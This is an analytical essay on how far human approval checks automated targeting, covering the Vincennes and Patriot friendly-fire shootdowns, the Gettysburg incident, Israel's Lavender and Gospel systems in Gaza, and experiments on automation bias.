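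The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no one in the navy faced disciplinary action. *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, also in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the investigators had faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. Crist had also reported an administrative censure. A memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci told him to withdraw it. Carlucci planned psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays. Crowe wanted an officer to confirm or reject any important report, such as one of a descent, that arrived just as the captain was about to fire.

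### How Patriot crews came to trust automatic mode

When the army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that units should not use automatic mode. As Hawley recounts, engineers had adapted the logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, where objects are harder to tell apart. Hawley and his colleagues found the logic too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

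Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because intercepting a ballistic missile was too fast and complex for people to control step by step. The army came out of the war confident in the system, and over the following years it used less experienced crews and trained them less. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a 2003 army briefing as saying that officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. Hawley had warned about overreliance in an unpublished paper in 1992.

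Patriot's job in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar.

### The Tornado

Before dawn on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, reports that a symbol on the Patriot battery's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic query to check whether the object was friendly and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

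The crew had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because it covered the many types used worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's flight path fitted this definition as the aircraft began to descend towards the runway. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, but the army had trained them to fire early and trust the system. Their training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms.

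Other safeguards had already failed. The Tornado's encrypted transponder probably had a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The battery's main communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider air picture. The planners of the return route had not accounted for the Patriots' positions. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

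A person launched the missile, but nearly everything the crew knew about the target came from the system whose classification they were supposed to check. Someone with another source of information, perhaps at battalion headquarters, could have told them that a friendly aircraft was returning to land.

### The F/A-18

Commanders responded by requiring units to keep their launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode, but they could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which gave people time for a second look.

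This extra step failed in the next shootdown. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system took for a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted to prepare to fire and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher engaged at once. The interceptor switched on its seeker near where the missile should have been and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

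The Patriot battery came much closer to firing by itself than the Vincennes did. People had chosen the mode and ordered the launcher released, but nobody had decided to shoot at that moment. Commanders had made operating a switch the human decision to fire, and the officer who gave the order either did not know what the switch would do or forgot under pressure.

### What the Defense Science Board found

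A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and had probably destroyed every one, and none caused damage or deaths.

Coalition aircraft, however, had made some 41,000 flights over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The two shootdowns were a small fraction of those flights, about one in 20,000, but because there were only nine real targets, they made up 18 per cent of all engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. To keep friendly aircraft below 1 per cent of engagements under those conditions, Patriot would have had to shoot down fewer than one per 450,000 flights or so.

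The task force blamed poor electronic identification, weak links between air defence systems, and Patriot's largely automatic way of operating. It said that operating this way would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. It wanted operators to have more control over the system's major actions, supported by changes to the software, displays and training.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot crews needed specific permission for each shot, which they might not have time to get if a ballistic missile was incoming. In Hawley's view, the order took Patriot "out of the fight". No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came, so the order was never tested against one. As with the extra restrictions that local commanders added in Afghanistan, a superior responded to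 a visible mistake by accepting a greater risk of a different kind of mistake. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

### The Gettysburg and the shootdowns of 2026

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, an Aegis ship like the Vincennes, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The jet was returning from a mission against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, to the carrier Harry S. Truman, which was in the same group of ships as the Gettysburg. A Business Insider report carried by Ubirata Online says the crew mistook two F/A-18s for Houthi anti-ship missiles and fired at both, narrowly missing the second. They also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. The pilot of the lost jet ejected.

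The navy's 152-page investigation, released a year later, describes a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also describes some of the causes as systemic. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the navy's investigators judged the shootdown preventable. In a press release reproduced by SeaWaves, the navy cited a lack of integrated training and said it had taken "appropriate accountability actions", a phrase that leaves unclear whom it punished, if anyone, or how.

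The error on the Gettysburg resembles the one on the Vincennes more than the F/A-18 loss in 2003, since a crew misidentified an aircraft and fired. But the navy had far less excuse for lacking information this time, because the Gettysburg fired at jets from its own group returning to the carrier, while the Vincennes faced an unknown aircraft from a hostile country.

Friendly fire happened again in the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran in February 2026. In March, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members survived (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*). In an early statement, Central Command acknowledged the mistake but left the cause to an investigation, so the statement does not show whether the defences fired automatically.

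An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and its pilot was rescued. Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash* reports that Iran's military alleged another F-16 had shot it down by mistake. Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Central Command was investigating whether friendly fire was responsible. If Iran's account is correct, the shot came from a fighter, not an air defence battery.

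### When fast threats justify automatic fire

Short decision times are a strong argument for delegating firing decisions to automated systems. A crew that insists on approving each shot during a large attack may lose the ship while it deliberates. Hawley, who has spent much of his career criticising the army's use of automatic mode, accepts that defending against many ballistic missiles at once requires a high level of automation. He also warns that operators who trust the system too little can interfere when a fast response is needed.

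Hawley objects that supervision of such a system is often nominal. A supervisor may watch for hours without seeing anything unusual, then have to understand a complicated situation almost at once. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air defence centre after the invasion, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at this. He says that developers and users claim to have met the requirement for "positive human control" when they have little more than "a warm body" at the controls, and that with a poorly trained crew the system is in effect fully automatic.

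Both arguments can be right, because they are strongest in different conditions. When many missiles are arriving and friendly aircraft have been told to stay away, automatic fire saves lives and puts few friendly aircraft at risk. Over Iraq in 2003, there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The need for speed justifies automatic mode for the minutes when an attack is likely, but not for a month of mostly friendly traffic. That distinction was hard to apply with Patriot because, as Hawley complains, its automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement.

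A machine might have done no better than the crew of the Vincennes. Software using the tapes' data would have had the correct altitude and the civilian code. But if its programmers had also followed the order to assume that aircraft from Iran were enemies, it might still have fired at an unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and did not answer. It might even have fired at 20 miles, where Rogers held back.

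Supervision can still help if operators know when to doubt the system and exactly what each control will do. Hawley reports that after 2003 the army changed its training to teach operators to question Patriot's classifications, and added oversight of engagement decisions. But crews still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient, and similar errors occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

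### Judging a decision made in seconds

The law of war judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them when they decided, not by what investigators learned afterwards. American military lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general tried at Nuremberg. In 1948 the tribunal cleared him of unlawful destruction in Norway because he had honestly, though wrongly, believed the destruction was militarily necessary. An honest belief is not enough on its own, because commanders must also make reasonable use of the information within their reach and take feasible precautions.

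Crowe applied this standard in his review of the Vincennes, writing that Rogers had to be judged on "what was in his mind at the time". The standard is a stronger defence for Rogers, who was directing a gun battle and relying on his advisers, than for the officer beside him. That officer needed only a moment to glance at the read-out, so the check was feasible even in the final minute.

The duties to spare civilians do not protect a force's own pilots, so reviewers of friendly fire usually apply military regulations instead. Hindsight is still a problem. In the F/A-18 case, an army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, arguing that the crew had done what the army had trained it to do and that the evidence looked clear only afterwards.

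The same standard is much more demanding when applied to the officials who set Patriot's broad missile definition, planned the return routes and designed the training, because they made those decisions months earlier and did not have to make them within a minute. The British inquiry treated those choices as contributory factors and made recommendations about some of them. Some of the danger was known beforehand. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and its task force was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it.

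## Approving machine-listed targets in Gaza

An Israeli intelligence officer told a journalist that early in the Gaza war he spent about 20 seconds on each man named by software before approving him as a bombing target. An officer deciding whether to bomb a man asleep at home has far more time than a ship's captain facing an incoming missile. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny that they worked this way. In both accounts a person approved every target, but the accounts differ on what that person checked.

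The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel. About 48 hours later Herzi Halevi, the military's chief of staff, told ministers that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army had not approved that many. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) takes this exchange from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, and also reports that by 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets. If the newspaper's account is right, the approval process was still limiting the bombing in the first days, and the prime minister wanted to remove that limit.

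### What the Gospel and Lavender do

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender are decision-support systems. The Gospel mainly proposes buildings and other objects, while Lavender covers people.

In June 2024 the IDF said that the Gospel combines intelligence and points analysts to objects that may be connected to armed groups, according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that the IDF used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that "the machine" produced 100 in one day during the fighting of May 2021. His figures are for proposed targets, not strikes. In 2023 the IDF first drew on a bank of home addresses, tunnels and other sites compiled over many years. When the bank ran low, it turned to the Gospel, which could quickly generate hundreds more targets, the NZ Herald reported.

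After the 2021 fighting, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the army had thrown away intelligence that analysts had examined and judged not to show a target. The Gospel software therefore lacked examples of harmless buildings that resemble targets, which it needs to tell the two apart. The institute's vice president hoped the army had since fixed this.

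Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. He interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI that generated targets. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the account, reported that Lavender uses surveillance data to score people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

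To build such a system, analysts first label people they already believe to be members. The software finds features those people share, then scores everyone else by how closely they match. Military publications examined by Human Rights Watch mention social connections, shared chat groups and repeated changes of phone or address, though the organisation could not confirm Lavender's exact inputs. People displaced by war also change addresses and borrow phones. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that Lavender, the Gospel and two other digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The labels can also be wrong. One of Abraham's sources said that the training data for Hamas operatives had included civil defence workers, which would lead the software to give high scores to people whose lives and work resemble those of rescuers.

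Someone must also choose the score above which a name goes on the list. Suppose 1,000 people score above 90, of whom 950 are fighters, and another 4,000 score between 70 and 90, of whom only half are fighters. Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 would lengthen the list from 1,000 names to 5,000 and increase the errors from 50 to 2,050, or from 5 to 41 per cent of the names. Whoever sets the cut-off does so before any officer sees an individual name. The IDF have not published a cut-off.

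The IDF denies that there is anything to publish. It told The Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Calling Lavender a database does not in itself contradict Abraham, because a database can store a score alongside other information, but denying any prediction does. An inspector with access to the software could quickly find out who is right.

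### The analyst's duty

IDF directives require analysts to examine each proposed target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and any stricter limits in the directives. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. According to the IDF's paper on its data technologies, the regulations also do not permit any technology to identify targets in place of people.

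That approval only starts the process. In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, a military source described five stages. After the intelligence work, separate staff plan the strike, lawyers review both the intelligence and the plan, and an operational commander approves it, rejects it or sends it back. The commander can still reconsider if new information arrives before the bomb falls. The source said that being in Lavender does not make a person a target, and that an AI system cannot be the sole basis for identifying one.

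### The twenty-second check

The officers who spoke to Abraham described much less scrutiny. They said that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to check why the software had chosen a name or look at the raw intelligence behind it. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

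He used those seconds to make sure the target was male. This check could catch a woman the software had listed by mistake, but not a male teacher or rescue worker. If one in ten wrongly listed people were women, checking the target's sex would catch at most a tenth of the errors, even if the officer spent ten minutes on it.

Abraham reported that the army then often attacked the listed men at home, usually at night, because they were easier to find there. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked them and helped the army bomb them once they had entered the family house. TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* cites three sources who said the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets to save more expensive ones. To save bombs, the army also would not strike a junior target in a high-rise, but if the target was in a building of a few floors, it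 could kill everyone inside. The military replied that unguided bombs are standard weapons and that trained pilots can drop them accurately.

Errors can also occur after a target is approved. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) recounts a soldier's story, from a 2026 documentary, of a man who went out and left his phone at home. The army bombed the apartment, and the soldier said the man's two young daughters died. Even a careful check of the father's name would not have prevented this, because the army was tracking his phone and nobody confirmed that he was with it.

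The military's directives and the officers' testimony could both be accurate, because an army can keep a rule that requires an independent examination while its commanders reward speed and never ask to see the examination. Abraham's sources go further and say the army itself waived the deeper check. If so, officers who spent 20 seconds on a name were following a newer instruction rather than ignoring the old one.

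An army that knows where a man sleeps every night can feasibly do more than a short check to verify who he is. An officer who defended Lavender told The Guardian that an army at war cannot investigate every junior militant thoroughly and has to accept some margin of error. A short check could also be justified if other analysts had already put hours of work into the file, but Abraham's sources said that nobody had to examine the underlying intelligence.

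In the interview *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss their analysis of Lavender, in which they concluded that the system violates international humanitarian law. Their conclusion depends on public accounts of how the IDF used Lavender, because the IDF has not given outsiders access to the system.

### How far the numbers go

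The sources told Abraham that the army knew the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases. According to Ynet, the figure came from a check of a random sample, after which the army approved wide use of the system. No outsider has audited this internal estimate.

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names on the list were wrong, 3,700 people did not belong on it. At 20 seconds a name, reviewing the whole list would have taken about 206 hours, or a little over four hours for each of fifty officers. At five minutes a name, the same fifty officers would have needed about six ten-hour days, and at an hour a name, 74. A somewhat better check was therefore practical, but a thorough one would have slowed the bombing a great deal.

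These figures illustrate scale only. The 37,000 is the highest number of people the system marked, and the public does not know how many of them an officer reviewed, approved or attacked. The 20 seconds is how long one officer usually spent on each target. The 3,700 wrong names are not a count of wrongful deaths, because the army may never have found or bombed some of those people, and a single strike on a house could kill a whole family. The error rate is also uncertain because it comes from a sample. If the army had checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the true rate could plausibly lie between 7 and 14 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 names. The checkers could compare Lavender's results only with existing intelligence files, so if Lavender repeated a mistake in the files, they would count it as correct.

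+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that in May 2025 a separate military database listed 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active fighters. It recorded about 8,900 of them, fewer than one in five, as certainly or probably dead. The military confirmed that the database exists but disputed the figures, according to Common Dreams. The military source quoted by JNS expected the final number of fighters killed to be "much larger" than the 15,000 the IDF had officially identified.

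### How many civilians an officer could risk

Two of Abraham's sources alleged that in the early weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior operative. Sources put the figure above 100 for the most senior commanders.

In December 2024 the New York Times published its own investigation, based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It traced the change to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel. The order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on many more kinds of target, including the most junior fighters, and each strike could risk killing up to 20 civilians. The records make this better evidence than Abraham's testimony alone, and both investigations found the same limit of 20.

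The IDF answered that such numbers determine which level of command must approve a strike, and do not generally set an acceptable number of civilian deaths. The officer must still judge whether the expected harm is excessive. Defenders of the IDF writing in The Cipher Brief accepted that the army had let tactical commanders approve strikes with higher expected civilian casualties than before, but objected that the Times had made the thresholds look like quotas every attack was meant to reach.

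Suppose mid-ranking officers can approve strikes expected to kill between 1 and 20 civilians, and they receive 100 such proposals. If they weigh each one and turn down 40, the threshold of 20 only determines who decides. If they approve 99, it has become a permission, whatever the order calls it. An intelligence soldier in the documentary described the second situation, saying that 20 "became the benchmark" for low-ranking Hamas members. Fabian's *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’* reported that the military said in 2026 that its directives had never given automatic approval for a fixed number of civilians. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026) reported that the military also denied ever having a threshold of 200 for senior commanders and said the real thresholds were "much lower". The military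 did not disclose them.

The level of approval changed again in August 2026. The IDF gave its Southern Command, the regional headquarters responsible for Gaza, authority to approve targeted killings there, according to *Israel changes targeted-killing policy against Hamas in Gaza* (Shoval, 2026). The new policy covers people who launch kites and those who direct them.

### Separating the software from the orders

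People, not software, decided that the army should bomb junior fighters in their homes. In an interview reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Abraham agreed that someone at a higher level chose to put more people on the lists, and that AI was the only practical way to do it. One of his sources called the junior fighters "garbage targets" because they had so little military importance.

In a hypothetical campaign, an army bombs the homes of 1,000 listed men, 100 of whom are not fighters. Each man dies with four relatives, all civilians. The strikes kill 4,100 civilians, including the 100 misidentified men. An approval step that caught every error would prevent 100 strikes and save 500 of those civilians. The other 3,600 would still die, because they are relatives of correctly identified fighters and the army's orders allow it to kill them. An order against striking junior men at home would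 save far more people than a perfect check.

But the software also affects the number of strikes. If analysts working by hand could have found only 100 of those men in the same time, the same orders would have killed about a tenth as many people. Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders already intended destruction on a huge scale and that AI supplied the means. He also points out that the law of war applies to attacks one at a time, so thousands of individual approvals reveal little about their total effect. It is plausible that AI supplied the means, given how quickly the army overcame its shortage of targets. Nobody outside the military can measure AI's contribution, because the IDF have not published how many strikes began with Lavender or the Gospel and how many with an analyst's own work.

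This also limits what a better approval step could have achieved, because even an officer who caught every wrong name would have had to apply commanders' rules on rank, homes and civilian deaths. Experiments on over-trust in machines suggest that officers may also miss errors when they try to find them.

### NAZA and the military's reply

Abraham returned to the subject with Rachel Szor in *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage, which opened at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026. Its central claim is that the army routinely built mass civilian deaths into its targeting decisions, according to *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026). In the film, 24 Israeli soldiers and officers speak anonymously, and one says commanders approved a strike on a single target that risked killing 500 civilians.

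The IDF published a 10-page response to the film on 1 October. It said it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike with an expected toll anywhere near 500. It also argued that the interviewees usually knew only the initial intelligence stage and mistook early estimates for final decisions. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* noted that the film's only evidence for the figure of 500 is one interviewee's word, and that its witnesses mostly describe different subjects rather than corroborating one another. Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film* reported the response of The Guardian, which produced the film, that its wider research drew on leaked classified documents and more than 100 sources, including senior commanders who took part in authorising strikes.

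The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* takes the military's objection further, questioning whether the people who described final decisions had seen any being made. This is a serious problem for the claim about 500 civilians, but much less of one for the twenty-second check, which belongs to the intelligence stage, where these witnesses worked. Later reviewers could have caught a wrong name, but only if they saw the evidence behind it. A lawyer who receives a file that wrongly calls a man a Hamas operative can assess proportionality carefully without discovering the mistake.

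People who took part in the later stages describe restraint. In *The airstrikes we canceled*, a reservist from the air force's planning and operations directorate calls the civilian estimate "a brake". When the estimate was high, planners chose a smaller bomb, changed the timing, issued a warning or dropped the strike. Defence sources told Ynet's *IDF* that approvers had rejected hundreds of potential targets because of proportionality or the possible presence of hostages. These rejections suggest that the later stages were more than a formality. But neither reason concerns mistaken identity, the error that an analyst checking Lavender's names was supposed to catch. Without the total number of proposals, the figure also doesn't show how often approvers rejected a target.

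### Reviews and consequences

The IDF say their assessments of strikes prompted reviews of hundreds of incidents, and that they respond to suspected crimes with discipline or criminal investigation where warranted. No public account names an officer punished for approving a listed name too quickly. If commanders had authorised the short check, an officer who used it would not have broken any order, and an inquiry would have to examine the people who changed the rule.

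The clearest consequences so far have followed public disclosures. Netanyahu demanded the prosecution of those who spoke in the film *NAZA*, and the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, told the military's top lawyer to examine legal measures against the film-makers. Both actions give future witnesses more reason to stay silent. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud services to Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit that developed Lavender, after The Guardian reported that the unit had used them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls.

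A United Nations commission has described Israel's conduct in Gaza as genocide, as +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* notes, and Israel rejects the finding. The finding concerns the intent behind the whole campaign and does not establish how long an analyst looked at a particular file.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a London defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF grant access to their systems. An inspector with access would not need to see everything. The most useful records would be:

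- the logs of which files an officer opened before approving each name, and for how long;
- the number of listed names that officers rejected, and why;
- Lavender's cut-off scores over time, with the size and method of the accuracy sample;
- the order of 7 October 2023 and the instructions that later replaced it.

The share of names that officers rejected would be especially informative. If the army's own sample found one name in ten to be wrong, officers who examined each person independently should have rejected about a tenth of the list. If they rejected almost nobody, Abraham's sources were right about the check. A rate near 10 per cent would favour the military's account, though officers could also reach it by rejecting the wrong people.

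Independent analysts could check the approvals by taking a random sample of approved names and reviewing the raw intelligence without seeing Lavender's score. The sample would need to include men the army approved but never attacked, because investigators who start from bombed houses would miss errors that killed nobody. To check the strikes, analysts would have to compare the estimate in each file with the people who actually died in the house, using witnesses and hospital records as well as video.

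## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

In an experiment, the researchers know the right answer to every case and choose when the machine's advice will be false, so they can count how often people accept false advice. Nobody outside the Israeli military can count how many of Lavender's mistakes Israeli officers caught, because outsiders don't know which names were wrong.

People can misjudge a machine's advice in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to check a machine's output too little. It leads people to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject sound machine advice. An officer who accepts a false target may kill civilians, and a crew that dismisses a genuine missile warning may lose its ship.

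Real cases can be hard to classify. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, on the grounds that Aegis had correctly identified an airliner. The ship's tapes suggest that the crew misread correct data rather than rejecting the system's advice.

### What an experiment has to measure

Researchers have to give participants both good and bad advice, at random, and record how often they accept each, because the overall acceptance rate does not measure whether people catch errors. Participants who follow a machine's advice in 80 cases out of 100 have done very well if the advice was right in exactly those 80, but badly if it was wrong in 40 of them.

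These experiments also need to record each participant's own answer before the advice arrives, because someone who agrees with bad advice may have made the same mistake independently. Some participants should get the same advice from a human analyst. If people follow the analyst as readily as the software, they are deferring to advisers in general, and replacing the software with an analyst would not solve the problem.

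### How many wrong targets get through

As before, e is the share of proposed targets that are wrong. Let d (called c in the earlier calculation) be the share of those errors that the person rejects, and f the share of correct targets that the person rejects. The share of approved targets that are wrong is then

e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the number of wrong targets that pass human review, and the denominator is the number of all targets that pass it. The table applies the formula to 1,000 proposed targets, using invented rates.

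| Machine's error rate (e) | Errors rejected (d) | Correct targets rejected (f) | Targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 5% | 925 | 70 | 7.6% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 865 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| 2% | 30% | 5% | 945 | 14 | 1.5% |

With a 10 per cent error rate, an approver who catches 30 per cent of the errors improves the list only slightly, while one who catches 90 per cent removes most of the danger. Rejections make the list more accurate only if d is higher than f, so an approver who rejects a tenth of everything at random, as in the third row, does not improve it.

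The share of strikes that are wrong can also mislead, so a force needs to know the number as well. If the approver in the second row became so cautious that he rejected half of the correct targets, the share would rise from 1.2 to 2.2 per cent, although the number of wrong strikes would still be 10.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers. Horowitz also led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09.

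Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as wing and tail shape. They practised five times with feedback, then classified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice from what the researchers called an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

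Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete novices distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot strike a better balance.

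The main measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the drop to 16 per cent could reflect either better judgement or stubbornness. A supplementary analysis suggests better judgement. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about half to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. But the evidence on real experts is thin, since only 25 of 9,016 respondents fully answered both questions about how AI works.

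Confidence in their own ability also affected how often people changed their answers on AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft right did so 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. Participants were more likely to follow a human analyst than AI if the adviser was well tested, but more likely to follow AI if the adviser was still in training.

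### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. They were among 529 cadets taking a compulsory course on international relations. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The paper measures automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of rounds, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. The 95 per cent confidence intervals (4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3) do not overlap. The paper also gives rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right.

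The results on algorithm aversion are much less clear. The paper reports rates of 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. Since the AI was right about half the time, those rates would mean people rejected roughly nine in ten sound recommendations. The count seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The measure therefore can't be used to estimate f.

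The 8.3 per cent figure does not give d either. Cadets caught fewer than the remaining 91.7 per cent of the errors, because some had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI agreed with it. The figure leaves them out because they did not switch, but in a targeting cell they would have approved a wrong target.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the cadets' better results. Their study can't establish that, because nobody assigned people to the academy at random. The cadets were also much better at the task during practice, getting 77 per cent correct against 52 per cent for the public, who did little better than guessing. The gap in results remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but neither had a detectable effect of its own, which casts doubt on the idea that knowing more about AI made the difference.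 The cadets were volunteers, the public had taken the test three years earlier, and one of the researchers works at the academy.

Still, the cadets, who were future officers, were not especially likely to defer to machines. This is useful evidence against a common worry, which Kahn and colleagues had considered, that officers under pressure to act quickly might defer more readily. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group barely distinguished between the two.

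### Advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. The researchers ran a simulated drone mission with 135 university students and then with 423 American adults online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried.

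A robot then gave its opinion. Participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. Beforehand, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction from a drone strike. The robot warned that it could make mistakes but didn't mention that its advice was random.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
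| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed with them, the online adults did worse than chance. When it agreed, participants who kept their answers became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement carried no information. The robot's appearance made little difference. A machine that gave its opinion in a text box changed people's identifications 65.1 per cent of the time, compared with 67.9 per cent for a talking humanoid.

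The participants' average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. The online group rated the robot as more capable than themselves, and nobody in either group learned whether an answer was right. If the robot had been as good as they believed, changing their answers would often have been sensible. The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they don't show that people trusted the robot because it was a machine.

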